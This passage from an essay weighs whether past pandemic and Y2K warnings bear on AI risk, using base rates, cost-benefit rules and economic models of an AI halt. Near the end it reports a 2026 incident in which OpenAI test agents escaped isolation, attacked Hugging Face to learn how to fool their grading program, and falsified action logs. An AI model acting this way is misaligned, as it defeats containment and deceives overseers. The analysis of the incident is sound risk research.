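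That director was David Sencer, co-author of the 2006 article, so he had an interest in defending the decision. Even so, he and Donald Millar concede that it was open to serious question. One member of the committee that recommended mass vaccination had wanted to stockpile the vaccine and wait. If officials had taken that advice, they would still have spent money on a false alarm, but the vaccine would not have made anyone ill. Most of the harm therefore came from the recommendation to vaccinate rather than from the warning that a pandemic was possible.

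The next warning was about H5N1, a bird flu virus that had begun to infect people in Asia. On 29 September 2005 David Nabarro, whom the United Nations had just put in charge of its response, said he was "almost certain there will be another pandemic soon". According to CIDRAP News (2005), he thought H5N1 would very likely soon spread easily between people, and said a pandemic could kill 5 million to 150 million. The next day WHO distanced itself from the top figure and offered a range of 2 million to 7.4 million (The Irish Times, *WHO dismisses claim flu pandemic could kill 150m*).

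Other estimates were higher. In CIDRAP News' *Scale of flu pandemic not predictable, WHO says*, Michael Osterholm, an American disease expert, says a pandemic could kill up to 177 million people. Another researcher suggests a billion, a figure WHO's head of influenza rejects as unscientific. With estimates ranging from 2 million to a billion deaths, almost any severe pandemic would have made at least one forecaster seem right.

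WHO's *Cumulative number of confirmed human cases for avian influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) lists 997 confirmed human infections and 478 deaths from 2003 to the end of March 2026. A flu pandemic did begin less than four years after Nabarro spoke, but a different virus caused it. He was right that a pandemic was coming soon and wrong that H5N1 would soon spread easily, and even the bottom of his range was much too high. A critic could therefore count this as one correct warning or one false alarm, depending on which of his statements they choose.

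A new strain of H1N1 caused the 2009 pandemic. WHO staff calculated that it could kill 2 million to 7 million people even on fairly mild assumptions, according to Mindplex's *The Big One* (2026). The official death count was only about 18,000, though later estimates are in the hundreds of thousands.

The American figures allow a closer comparison. In August 2009, the *Report to the President on U.S. Preparations for 2009-H1N1 Influenza*, by the president's council of scientific advisers (PCAST), set out a plausible scenario. *Estimating the burden of 2009 pandemic influenza A (H1N1)* (2011) estimates what happened in the twelve months from April 2009.

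| United States | Scenario of August 2009 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People with symptoms | 60 to 120 million | 61 million |
| Hospital admissions | Up to 1.8 million | 274,000 |
| Deaths | 30,000 to 90,000 | 12,500 |

The advisers estimated fairly accurately how far the virus would spread but greatly overestimated how severe it would be. They also expected most of the deaths to be among children and younger adults, and 87% of the people who died were under 65. They had stressed that they were offering a scenario for planners, not a prediction.

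According to LSE, British officials planned for up to 65,000 deaths from swine flu in 2009, and some journalists reported that figure as a forecast. A timeline published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) lists 457 deaths by 18 March 2010. The response cost £1.2 billion. To people in London the warning looked like a false alarm, but it would have been harder to call it one in Mexico City. Infection Control Today describes a later study that found death rates almost 20 times higher in some countries in the Americas than elsewhere. Mexico, Argentina and Brazil were the worst affected, and most of Europe was among the least affected.

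The memory of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic influenced the early debate about COVID-19. Richard Schabas, a former chief medical officer of Ontario, had called WHO the "World Hysteria Organization" over H1N1. On 3 March 2020 the American radio host Dennis Prager proposed the same name and listed SARS and swine flu as earlier cases of hysteria. Prager was using a crude base rate, and most of the recent alarms he could have listed had come to much less than people feared. But he was wrong to rely on it when far better evidence was available. Doctors in Wuhan and northern Italy were already treating large numbers of patients with the new disease. A base rate is most useful when little else is known, and detailed evidence about the danger should soon outweigh it.

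### Ebola, Y2K and the preparedness paradox

The preparedness paradox is that a warning that leads to prevention later looks like a false alarm. In September 2014 the CDC projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 550,000 Ebola cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million including unreported ones. By that date the two countries had reported about 19,000. The whole West African epidemic ended with about 28,600 reported cases and 11,300 deaths.

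The projection assumed that nobody would do anything more to stop the disease. In the same model, the epidemic was almost over by January if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings where they were unlikely to infect anyone, and the dead were buried safely. Foreign governments and charities then sent staff and money, and West Africans changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. These efforts probably prevented a great many cases, but nobody can say how many. Infections in Liberia were already falling before most of the American-built treatment units opened, so errors in the model probably explain some of the gap between the projected and actual numbers of cases.

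Y2K is the best-known case outside medicine. Many computer programs stored the year as two digits, and programmers warned that on 1 January 2000 these programs would treat the year as 1900. People feared failures in banks, power grids and air traffic control. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and Russia and the United States cooperated to prevent false alerts of a nuclear attack. The day passed without major disruption.

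The Y2K fault was real. An uncorrected hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. But countries such as Italy, which started late and spent much less, also came through without serious trouble. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries depended less on old software and benefited from repairs that American companies had already made. Both sides have a point, and some people probably spent too much on the problem.

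Cases like these prevent a simple tally. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that experts gave ten warnings. Two came true, five came to nothing although nobody acted, and three came to nothing after a large effort at prevention. The base rate is 20% if we count the last three as false alarms, 50% if we count them as correct, and 29% if we leave them out. Ignored warnings are easier to score than heeded ones, which is one reason stories about Cassandras are so much more common than stories about people who gave a warning in time.

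People can also use the paradox as an excuse, because they can claim that prevention worked after almost any failed warning. One check is to look at people who took no precautions. In 1976 the virus did not spread among the large majority of Americans who never had the vaccine, or in countries without a vaccination campaign, so vaccination cannot explain why there was no pandemic.

Often a warning proves neither entirely right nor entirely wrong. Deirdre Hine, who led the official review of Britain's response to H1N1, told reporters that the response had probably saved the lives of some young children, though "we can't actually identify the number" (The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn*). Even a warning that doesn't come true can be useful later. PCAST found that American preparations for H5N1, which had not caused a pandemic, made it easier to respond to H1N1.

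### Clarke and Eddy's test

If nobody can count the warnings, another approach is to look for features that correct ones share. Clarke and Eddy try this with the Cassandra Coefficient, which they based on past disasters and then applied to AI, pandemics, gene editing, asteroid impacts and rapid sea-level rise.

Clarke explained its four parts in an interview with Big Think. He considers the person giving the warning the most important part. Cassandras are recognised experts who work from data, often from a programme they run themselves, and they see a pattern in it that colleagues miss. They feel personally responsible for raising the alarm and become more insistent, sometimes unpleasantly so, when nobody listens. They have typically never predicted a disaster before.

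Even when someone clearly has the power to act on a warning, that person may have come into office with other plans or may lack the training to follow the argument. Harry Markopolos, a quantitative analyst, went to the US Securities and Exchange Commission six times with formulas and charts showing that Madoff was running a fraud, but the lawyers he spoke to did not understand them.

The third part is the issue itself. People resist a warning if the issue is complex or would require enormous changes, and above all if nothing like it has happened before. Clarke calls this last reaction "first occurrence syndrome", and the book calls it "initial occurrence syndrome". As an example, Clarke says that people laughed when he and Eddy asked them about the risk of an asteroid destroying a city.

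For the last part of the template, Clarke asks whether critics dispute the data or merely reject the conclusion. His example is the climate scientist James Hansen, who expects the sea to rise much faster than the United Nations' panel does. Other experts told Clarke that Hansen was making leaps of faith, but none said his data were wrong. Hansen replied that he could not melt Greenland repeatedly to prove his point. Clarke and Eddy call the critics' attitude "scientific reticence", and worry that by the time everyone accepts the evidence, it will be too late.

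Much of this explains why people ignore warnings but doesn't show that the warnings are true. Initial occurrence syndrome fits the British officials who assumed that a new coronavirus could cause no more than a SARS-sized outbreak. It also fits the reaction to AI risk, since no AI system has caused a catastrophe. But every imaginary danger is also unprecedented, and people dismiss those just as readily.

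A larger problem is that Clarke and Eddy derived the criteria mainly from warnings that came true. Finding out whether a trait distinguishes correct warnings requires checking how often it appears in failed ones. The officials of 1976 would have done well on several criteria. They were recognised experts with laboratory evidence of a new virus, they felt responsible for acting, and hardly anyone disputed their data. The data were correct, but the inference from one army base to the whole world was wrong, and Clarke's test of inviting other experts to prove the data wrong would not have caught that error.

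One of Clarke's criteria for a true Cassandra is that the person has typically never predicted a disaster before. By that criterion, Gates's famous warning about pandemics counts slightly against his warning about AI. People who cite his record assume it counts in his favor, and they are probably right, because a correct warning should not lower anyone's credibility. The criterion makes more sense as protection against people who predict a new disaster every year.

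McCluskey gave the Madoff warnings a low score because he rated two of the four parts low, the issue and the critics. He rated the person giving the warning high and the decision-makers moderate. He then started on several other warnings, including those about al-Qaeda in the late 1990s, the shortage of internet addresses and "dihydrogen monoxide", a joke name for water. He answered each with "a firm 'maybe'". A method that gives much the same answer for al-Qaeda and water does not distinguish well between sound and unsound warnings, although McCluskey was one reader applying loosely defined criteria and did not finish the later analyses.

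McCluskey gives the book some credit for making him less certain, but thinks Clarke and Eddy wanted readers to become more confident in individual Cassandras. He also found mistakes in the chapter on AI. Clarke and Eddy write that nearly every relevant expert expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, within seventy years. McCluskey says fewer than half did, and suspects Clarke and Eddy confused this with predictions of human-level AI. The error matters in a book about judging warnings because a reader who believes that experts nearly all agree will not look hard at the critics.

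If he is right that people would complain of unpreparedness however well officials were doing, their complaints are weak evidence of bad preparation. Suppose critics would complain 95% of the time if a country were badly prepared and 90% of the time if it were well prepared. Hearing a complaint should then raise someone's probability of bad preparation only from 50% to about 51%.

General complaints can be made whether or not they are true, but detailed ones are much less likely to be made if they are false. Nobody would have reported that the American stockpile was missing most of its masks if the masks had been there. Likewise, people would probably say that the world is not ready for AI under almost any government, but testers would not report that a particular model can help novices make a weapon if they had found that it could not.

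### Whether AI warners have cried wolf

Some critics say that people who worry about AI have already used up their credibility. In late 2024, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, described how people begin to discount the warnings when companies keep releasing new systems and the world does not end.

Alexander replied to this kind of charge in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. He imagines a patient who wants to take an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may be unsafe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and at 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had said each time only that the next dose might be dangerous, and three harmless doses did not refute that. Alexander sees the same mistake in people who cite the safety of earlier, smaller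 AI models to mock proposals to test ever larger ones.

How much an uneventful outcome should count against a warning depends on how likely the disaster was said to be. In an example from the war in Ukraine, Alexander compares a theory that each new type of weapon the United States supplies has a 2% chance of provoking Russia to use a nuclear weapon with a theory that the chance is zero. Someone who starts at even odds and sees three deliveries pass without incident should multiply the odds on the first theory by 0.98³, or about 0.94, which lowers its probability from 50% to 48.5%. If the first theory had put the chance at 98% each time, three uneventful deliveries would have reduced its probability to almost zero.

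Alexander limits the reply to dangers that grow until they become almost certain. A drug is toxic at some dose, and he thinks AI must become powerful at some level of technology. He contrasts these cases with a pundit who predicts before every election that one party will set up a dictatorship. Nothing makes a dictatorship more likely with each election, so listeners should stop paying attention to her after several of her confident predictions fail.

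Several readers objected in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that failed cautions must still count as some evidence. One asked how many harmless doses the doctor would need to see before admitting that the drug was safe. Another answered with the example of someone who is 99% sure that something will happen, and thinks it equally likely on each of the next 1,000 days. A quiet first day should hardly change their estimate. But after 990 quiet days, the part of their original estimate that still allows for it to happen is 99% × 1%, or 0.99%. They also gave a 1% chance at the start that it would never happen, so the odds should now be about even.

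The doctor's case also assumes that a lethal dose exists. That assumption is reasonable for misuse of AI, where Alexander's own examples are hacking important systems and helping terrorists, since criminals already use AI in cyberattacks. It is much less secure for loss of control, where much of the disagreement is about whether AI will eventually become uncontrollable if it becomes powerful enough. Each more capable model that stays under control is therefore some evidence against the fear, though the evidence is weak if the people warning expected trouble only from far more capable systems.

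Failed predictions with dates attached would be the strongest evidence that AI warners have cried wolf, but the best-known examples are weaker. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of its language model GPT-2, citing concerns about misuse such as disinformation, though people now remember the company as claiming that the model was a danger to the world. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement gives no date. Some proposals did set their limits too low. Also in 2023, The Future Society, a non-profit, wanted audits and strict security for models trained with as few as 10²³ arithmetic operations, although Meta had already released a model above that limit for anyone to download. Critics can fairly call that excessive caution, but it was a proposed rule, not a forecast.

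Because these warnings give no dates, they cannot be refuted or build up a record of success. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, made a more testable prediction in 2023, when he said that AI smarter than people would arrive within 5 to 20 years. Nobody can call that prediction a failure before 2043, and even if it comes true, it will not show that such AI is dangerous.

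## When a warning deserves action before it is proved

One version of the argument from COVID-19 does not depend on anyone's track record, because it does not require the warning to be right. Scott Alexander made it in April 2020 in the Slate Star Codex essay *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, which is about the coronavirus and does not discuss AI. He argues that a 10% chance of a devastating pandemic was already reason enough to act, and that journalists and officials went wrong by waiting for proof.

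The Cassandra argument uses the outcome of COVID-19 as evidence that experts should be believed. The outcome hardly matters in Alexander's version. If the outbreak had died out in March 2020, people who had prepared for a 10% risk would still have been right to do so. His argument still depends on premise 3, that acting would prevent much of the harm, and on a believable probability, which for AI has to come from evidence about AI.

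### How hard COVID-19 was to forecast

Alexander's main evidence comes from superforecasters, people the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified as unusually accurate forecasters. On 20 February 2020 they gave a 3% chance that WHO would report more than 200,000 cases a month later. According to the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication's *It's the ignorance, stupid*, they saw no reason to change this estimate two weeks later. Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020) puts their estimate at only 13% on 13 March, after WHO had declared a pandemic. The count passed 200,000 within a week. A public version of the question, Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), closed on 19 March with "more than 200,000" as the answer.

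The question was narrower than Alexander's use of it suggests. It was about the number of reported cases on a certain date, which depended on how many people each country tested. The superforecasters knew a pandemic was under way when they gave 13% in March, so their 3% in February was not their estimate of the chance of a pandemic. Some specialists already thought a pandemic was likely in February. Daily Kos' *There are officially 67,000 cases of COVID-19* quotes a Harvard epidemiologist who told The Wall Street Journal in the middle of that month that he expected a pandemic and that, if one occurred, it would probably infect 40% to 70% of the world's people within a year.

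Alexander also cites the stock market, which he says peaked on 12 February and did not start plummeting until mid-March. American share indexes did close at records on 12 February, when new cases had fallen for a second day (Schaeffer's Investment Research's *Stocks Score Record Closes as S&P, Nasdaq Win Third Straight* (2020)). But the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed even higher on 19 February (Wieczner's *A devastating day leaves the Dow only 210 points from bear market* (2020)). Fortune (2020) reported that it then fell 11% in the last week of February, its worst week since the financial crisis. Investors therefore started selling heavily about two weeks earlier than Alexander says. Share prices are also a poor guide to deaths, because they reflect expected profits. By 5 June 2020, when the pandemic was far from over, the S&P 500 was only 5.7% below its February record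 (When and Where in Boston's *Stock market plunges due to concerns about the coronavirus*).

These corrections barely weaken his argument. The scale of the outbreak was still hard to forecast in mid-February, and if some experts already thought a pandemic more likely than not, the case for acting was stronger than he claimed.

### Waiting for proof

Alexander thinks the people who did well in early 2020 were no better at forecasting than anyone else, but reacted differently to the same probability. He illustrates this with a survey he ran on a forum about probabilistic reasoning. Many of its frequent users had paid to have their brains frozen after death, in case future technology could revive them. The frequent users put the chance of success at 12%, while a comparison group with no interest in the procedure put it at 15%. The comparison group apparently took 15% to mean that freezing wouldn't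 work, whereas the frequent users thought a 12% chance of another life was worth the price. Alexander concedes that both figures may be much too high.

Journalists said in their defence that they had only relayed what experts told them. Alexander accepts this but asks what probability the experts had in mind. If it was 10%, he writes, the headline should have announced a 10% chance of a pandemic that would kill hundreds of thousands and wreck the global economy.

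Alexander praises, among others, Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who wrote in February 2020 that preparing for the virus was a civic duty. He found that she had given much the same warning about Ebola in 2014 and had quoted a CDC projection that turned out far too high. He does not count this against her, because she had said only that the epidemic might become a catastrophe. That is fair for two warnings, but readers could judge a longer series only if she had stated probabilities.

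Alexander's other main example is Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox. On 6 February 2020 she wrote that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic", but that nobody could rule one out, and she later advised readers to buy food and supplies. Alexander says her prediction was wrong and her advice exactly right. Zucker's essay *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, which applies Alexander's argument to AI, recounts what Piper wrote on Twitter that March. She said she had told her family in early February to plan for quarantine, but had softened her published articles because she didn't want to sound alarmist or get ahead of health officials. She may therefore have given good advice partly because she was more worried than her articles suggested.

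Alexander took his list of other people who got it right, including Bill Gates, from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *On "armchair epidemiology"*. Alexander was guessing when he suggested that they held the same probabilities as the experts, since hardly any of them had published a number. Aaronson's account of his own thinking is better evidence. By the second half of February he accepted that millions of people might die, but he took several more weeks to act on that belief. In the comments, David Karger asked how many other unconventional thinkers had been wrong about the virus, which again raises the problem of selection.

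### The rule and pandemic preparedness

Alexander recommends a cost-benefit analysis but does not carry one out. The usual rule is to act when

*p* × *L* × *s* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the disaster, *L* is the loss it would cause, *s* is the share of that loss that the action would prevent, and *C* is the cost of acting. Anyone unsure of one quantity can turn the rule round. Dividing the cost by the expected loss, *p* × *L*, gives the share that the action must prevent to be worth its price.

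The rule only partly supports Alexander's claim that a 10% or 20% chance of catastrophe justified tough measures such as quarantine and social distancing. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites an earlier estimate that Americans should have been willing to give up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming that it would kill 0.44% of them. A 10% chance of the same pandemic would justify giving up at most 2.8%. The American economy lost about 4% of GDP as people stayed at home. Measures that expensive would fail the rule at 10% even if they worked perfectly. At 20%, they would pass if they prevented more than about 70% of the pandemic's harm. Masks, testing and cancelled conferences cost far less and pass easily at either probability.

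Preparedness is easier to assess, because economists have published estimates for most of the quantities. In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) used records of epidemics since 1600 to estimate that a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 has about a 1% chance of starting in any year. Multiplying that chance by the International Monetary Fund's figure of $13.8 trillion in lost output gives an expected loss of $138 billion a year. The paper also counts deaths, lost schooling and pandemics of other sizes, which raises the expected loss to $712 billion a year. Under other plausible assumptions, its estimate ranges from $350 billion to $2.1 trillion.

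Estimates of the cost of pandemic preparedness differ because they cover different countries and activities. The World Bank and WHO, in *Analysis of Pandemic Preparedness*, put the need at $31.1 billion a year for low- and middle-income countries and shared international work. The G20 High Level Independent Panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025) sets a minimum of $110 billion to $220 billion a year for the whole world, including what governments already spend.

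| Yearly cost of preparedness | Expected yearly loss | Share of the loss it must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| $31.1 billion | $138 billion (lost output only) | 23% |
| $31.1 billion | $712 billion (all losses) | 4% |
| $110 to $220 billion | $138 billion (lost output only) | 80% to 159% |
| $110 to $220 billion | $712 billion (all losses) | 15% to 31% |

The top two rows somewhat overstate the case for preparing, because they compare worldwide losses with a cost that leaves out what rich countries spend at home. The third shows that the larger budget is hard or impossible to justify by lost output alone. Every version looks reasonable once deaths are included, provided that preparation prevents a sizable share of the harm.

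That share is the least certain of the four quantities. The G20 panel reports that the world spent just over $100 billion a year on preparedness from 2016 to 2020 and was still largely unprepared for COVID-19. Comparing countries in the GHS Index doesn't give a reliable figure either.

Specific measures are easier to judge. Glennerster and colleagues propose spending $60 billion at once and $5 billion a year afterwards on factories and supplies, enough to make vaccine for 70% of the world's people within six months of a new virus appearing. Discounted at 4% a year, the programme costs about $185 billion, against expected pandemic losses of nearly $18 trillion, so it would pay for itself by preventing about 1% of those losses. Even allowing for vaccines that fail and people who refuse them, they estimate a net gain of more than $500 billion compared with waiting until the next pandemic to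 invest.

The case for preparing was just as strong before COVID-19, though the figures above were published afterwards and hindsight could be influencing the result. PreventionWeb describes a 2018 study in which Victoria Fan and colleagues put the expected cost of pandemics at $500 billion a year. The World Bank's *Pandemic Preparedness Financing* estimates that most countries could reach an acceptable standard of preparedness for about $1.69 per person a year, within the range that the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board gave in 2019. That is roughly $13 billion a year worldwide, which would pay for itself by preventing less than 3% of the expected loss. A finance minister could have done this calculation without believing any particular virologist's warning.

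### The same sum for AI

Nobody has comparable figures for AI. The next table uses invented numbers only to show how the answer depends on each quantity. In the first row, an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening over ten years and would cause a loss of $100 trillion, and a $50 billion safety programme would prevent a tenth of that loss. Each later row changes one quantity by a factor of ten.

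| Case | Probability | Loss | Share prevented | Expected benefit | Cost | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | $100 trillion | 10% | $100 billion | $50 billion | Yes |
| Less likely | 0.1% | $100 trillion | 10% | $10 billion | $50 billion | No |
| Smaller loss | 1% | $10 trillion | 10% | $10 billion | $50 billion | No |
| Less effective | 1% | $100 trillion | 1% | $10 billion | $50 billion | No |
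| More expensive | 1% | $100 trillion | 10% | $100 billion | $500 billion | No |

Informed people disagree about the probability of harm by far more than a factor of ten, and public debate concentrates on that disagreement. An error of the same size in estimating the share of that harm that action would prevent matters just as much, but there is much less research on it.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has made the most careful attempt to calculate how much to spend on reducing AI risk, using COVID-19 as a benchmark. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than GDP per head. In his main case, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everybody after ten years. Safety work could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable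 part. On these assumptions, the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety work every year, even if it places no value on future generations.

Jones also works out when a country should spend nothing. In his main case, avoiding the removable risk is worth about 0.6 of a year's GDP. He multiplies this by the ten years of spending and by one half, the share of that risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, which gives 3. Spending is worthwhile if the result is above 1. With a risk of 0.1% instead of 1%, the result falls to 0.3 and the country should spend nothing. In 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best amount was zero in about a third and at least 1% of GDP in about two-thirds. These proportions depend on the ranges Jones chose, and he had no data to guide his range for the effectiveness of safety work, so they are not the odds that spending is wise.

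He admits that his benchmark has limits, and that nobody has shown that 4% of GDP was the right amount to lose to COVID-19. The evidence for the two risks also differs. By the time Americans stayed at home, the virus was known to be among them, and doctors could estimate how many of the infected would die. A 1% chance of extinction from AI may mean a similar risk for each person, but that estimate rests on opinion, and a government could reasonably want better evidence before spending as much.

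### Many warnings and one budget

A measure can pass the test and still be a poor use of money because other measures would do more good. *How feasible is it to mobilize $31 billion a year* calculates that the poorest countries would have to spend an average of 37% of their government health budgets on preparedness to meet the World Bank and WHO target. A health minister who did this would take money from malaria control and childhood vaccination, which protect people from diseases that are certain to kill every year.

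The usual answer is to rank measures by what they achieve per dollar and start at the top. In poor countries, much of pandemic preparedness may well rank below malaria control, which is an argument for richer countries to pay for it. Measures that work against several dangers at once rank higher. Spare vaccine capacity would help against a natural virus, a laboratory accident or a pathogen designed with AI, and by Glennerster and colleagues' estimates it is worth buying for natural pandemics alone. Ranking helps less when the shortage is of officials' attention rather than money, as it was when the British government moved its pandemic planners to work on Brexit.

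### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Zucker writes that even a modest chance that AI will change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did should dominate planning, because the size of the change outweighs everything else. Applied to tiny chances, the same reasoning could justify almost anything, because a large enough loss multiplied by one in a billion is still huge, and anybody can invent a larger loss.

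The American judge Richard Posner made this kind of calculation for a particle collider in New York that a few people feared might destroy the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) reviews his figures. He valued the research at $2.1 billion and put the costs at $1.7 billion. He estimated the chance of catastrophe at one in a million over ten years and the discounted cost of human extinction at $500 trillion. The expected loss is therefore $500 million, which turns a gain of $400 million into a net loss of $100 million. But Posner chose the value of the research arbitrarily. And if he had priced extinction at $390 trillion, an equally defensible guess, the collider would have shown a net gain of $10 million.

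The rule can't decide the matter when the inputs are this uncertain. The objection is much weaker against Alexander, whose 10% is the kind of probability people insure against. It is also weaker against Jones's calculation, which counts only people now alive. That keeps the loss finite, and under his model the best amount to spend is zero when the risk is small enough. The objection is strongest against arguments that count trillions of possible future people, because almost any probability above zero would then be enough to justify action.

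### The price of false alarms

If people act on every 10% risk, about nine alarms in ten will be false. Each costs money, and some do further damage, as the 1976 vaccination campaign did. To include this, add to the cost the harm done by a false alarm, *F*, multiplied by the chance that the alarm is false:

*p* × *L* × *s* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *F*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a 10% risk gives a measure an expected benefit of $10 billion, and that the measure costs $4 billion. If a false alarm would do $5 billion of harm, the 90% chance of one adds $4.5 billion to the cost. The total is $8.5 billion, so the measure is worth taking. If a false alarm would do $8 billion of harm, the total is $11.2 billion and the measure is not worth taking. Lost trust after a false alarm also makes the next warning less useful, because fewer people will follow its advice.

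Alexander proposes publishing the probability, so that nobody can later claim to have been promised a disaster. This only partly works. As he says himself, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 29% chance of winning in 2016, and most people took that to mean Trump would lose. A better reply is that false reassurance damages trust too. Vox asked on Twitter in January 2020 whether the virus would become a deadly pandemic and answered "No", and Aaronson says the performance of the American health agencies destroyed his faith in them. Governments can largely avoid the problem by taking quiet measures, since they can stockpile masks or pay for laboratory tests of AI models without alarming anybody.

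### Halting AI development

The most serious difficulty is that people who accept the same warning propose actions that require very different sacrifices. A country that stockpiles masks and never needs them loses only the small sum it spent. A long halt to AI development would sacrifice whatever benefits the technology would have brought in the meantime, possibly including cures for diseases that kill millions of people every year.

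Suppose again that the chance of catastrophe is 1% over ten years and the loss would be $100 trillion, so the expected loss is $1 trillion. A programme to test models for dangerous abilities, at $1 billion a year, would have to prevent only 1% of that expected loss to justify its cost. A halt that cost 1% of world output, or about $1.1 trillion a year, would cost $11 trillion over the decade, which is more than the expected loss even if the halt removed the danger completely. For someone who puts the probability at 20%, the same halt would be justified if it prevented more than 55% of the expected loss. These figures are also invented, but they show how two people who agree about testing can disagree about a halt because they estimate the probability differently.

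Agreeing about the risk would not end that disagreement. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that a planner acting for humanity might prefer not to develop AI capable of replacing all human labour if some risk of extinction remained. That result reverses only if extra wealth can keep adding to people's welfare without limit. Jones (2025), in a set of slides, imagines AI that greatly speeds up economic growth but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. People for whom extra wealth soon loses its value would accept a risk of 2% or less. If the same AI also halved death rates, they would accept about 25%, because someone who expects to die of cancer has less to lose by gambling on a cure. Whether to accept the risk therefore depends on how much good AI would do, which is as uncertain as the harm.

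How much of the loss a halt would prevent also depends on who takes part. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones says each AI company can reason that slowing down alone would change nothing, since its rivals would carry on. A halt by one company might prevent almost none of the loss, while a halt that every major country enforced could prevent most of it. Growiec and Prettner find heavy spending on safety research worthwhile even on the assumption most favourable to developing AI. Some of that research, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, would also give governments better estimates of the risk before they decided whether to impose a halt.

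## How far warnings about AI resemble warnings about pandemics

Premise 4 of the Cassandra argument is that warnings about AI resemble the pandemic warnings in the respects that matter, which are those that affect how likely a warning is to be right or how much good it would do to act on it. Warnings about misuse of AI and warnings about loss of control often differ in how closely they resemble the pandemic warnings.

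### Past cases and the July attack

Pandemics keep happening, so Glennerster and colleagues could base their estimate of a 1% yearly chance on past epidemics. Other economists may prefer a different figure, but they can consult the same history.

No AI system has caused a catastrophe. The blogger titotal writes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that too few people have died because of AI for anyone to plot a trend. Even if someone could, the trend would describe today's AI rather than the future systems that people fear.

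People who worry about AI can reply that smaller incidents have begun to fill this gap. The most striking came in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing whether its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could break into software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the findings from six days at the company. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and were looking for a way to fool the program that marked their work. The main aim of the attack seems to have been to learn how that program operated. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and succeeded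 in small ways in about 7% of the records the investigators examined.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called the July attack a warning shot. SARS and MERS were warning shots for Taiwan and South Korea, and the attack resembles them in one way. It gives people who fear loss of control a real case in which AI agents got round their isolation, worked together and tried to hide what they had done.

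The resemblance is weaker in other ways. SARS killed more than 700 people, and nobody died in the July incident. Those viruses also did on a small scale what a pandemic virus does on a large one, whereas the agents were trying to pass a test. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the agents ran without the safeguards in its products, and that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype OpenAI never intended to release. This is a good reason not to draw conclusions about the products people use, but it is less reassuring about what happens inside the company, which runs its prototypes before anyone outside sees them.

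The evidence is also harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators covered, supplied the data and could remove anything it had not made public. According to Greenblatt, the company has disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and that the breach of its own systems continued after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, though they say they knew that companies might stop inviting outsiders in after a bad experience.

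SARS also misled British officials as a warning, because they assumed that no new coronavirus could do worse. People who assume that AI agents could do nothing worse than the July attack would be making the same mistake. But larger disasters don't always follow smaller ones. H5N1 bird flu, for example, has never started a pandemic.

### How the harm would come about

By 2019 specialists knew in detail how a respiratory virus moves from animals to people and then from person to person, and they could estimate how many people would die at a given fatality rate. They did not know which virus would come next, and many of them misjudged coronaviruses, but they understood transmission well enough to say where masks, tests and isolation would interrupt it.

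Nothing comparable exists for loss of control. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examine the reasons that participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave for their estimates of extinction risk. Some participants imagined an AI that persuades people to give it control of critical systems. Others imagined one that cools the planet because computers run better in the cold, and wipes out humanity by accident. Still others were less worried because they thought an AI would look for resources in space. These are stories about what might happen, and a government can't use them to decide which step to prevent.

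Forecasters have a better basis for predicting smaller disasters, partly because engineers already understand how a power grid fails. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed a panel in May and June 2026 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Panel members most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

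The viruses behind SARS and COVID-19 worked in much the same way, so knowledge of SARS carried over to COVID-19. A faulty AI program in a hospital has much less in common with an AI that takes control from humanity, so knowledge of the first carries over less to the second. The July attack is somewhat closer to a takeover, because agents worked together against the wishes of the people running them, but it does not show how they would go on to kill millions of people.

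Not knowing how a disaster would happen does not prove that we are safe. Garrett's 1994 warning was reasonable even though she could not say which virus to fear. But a general warning mostly supports general preparations, such as the better disease surveillance she asked for. The nearest equivalent for AI is testing and monitoring.

### What AI researchers think

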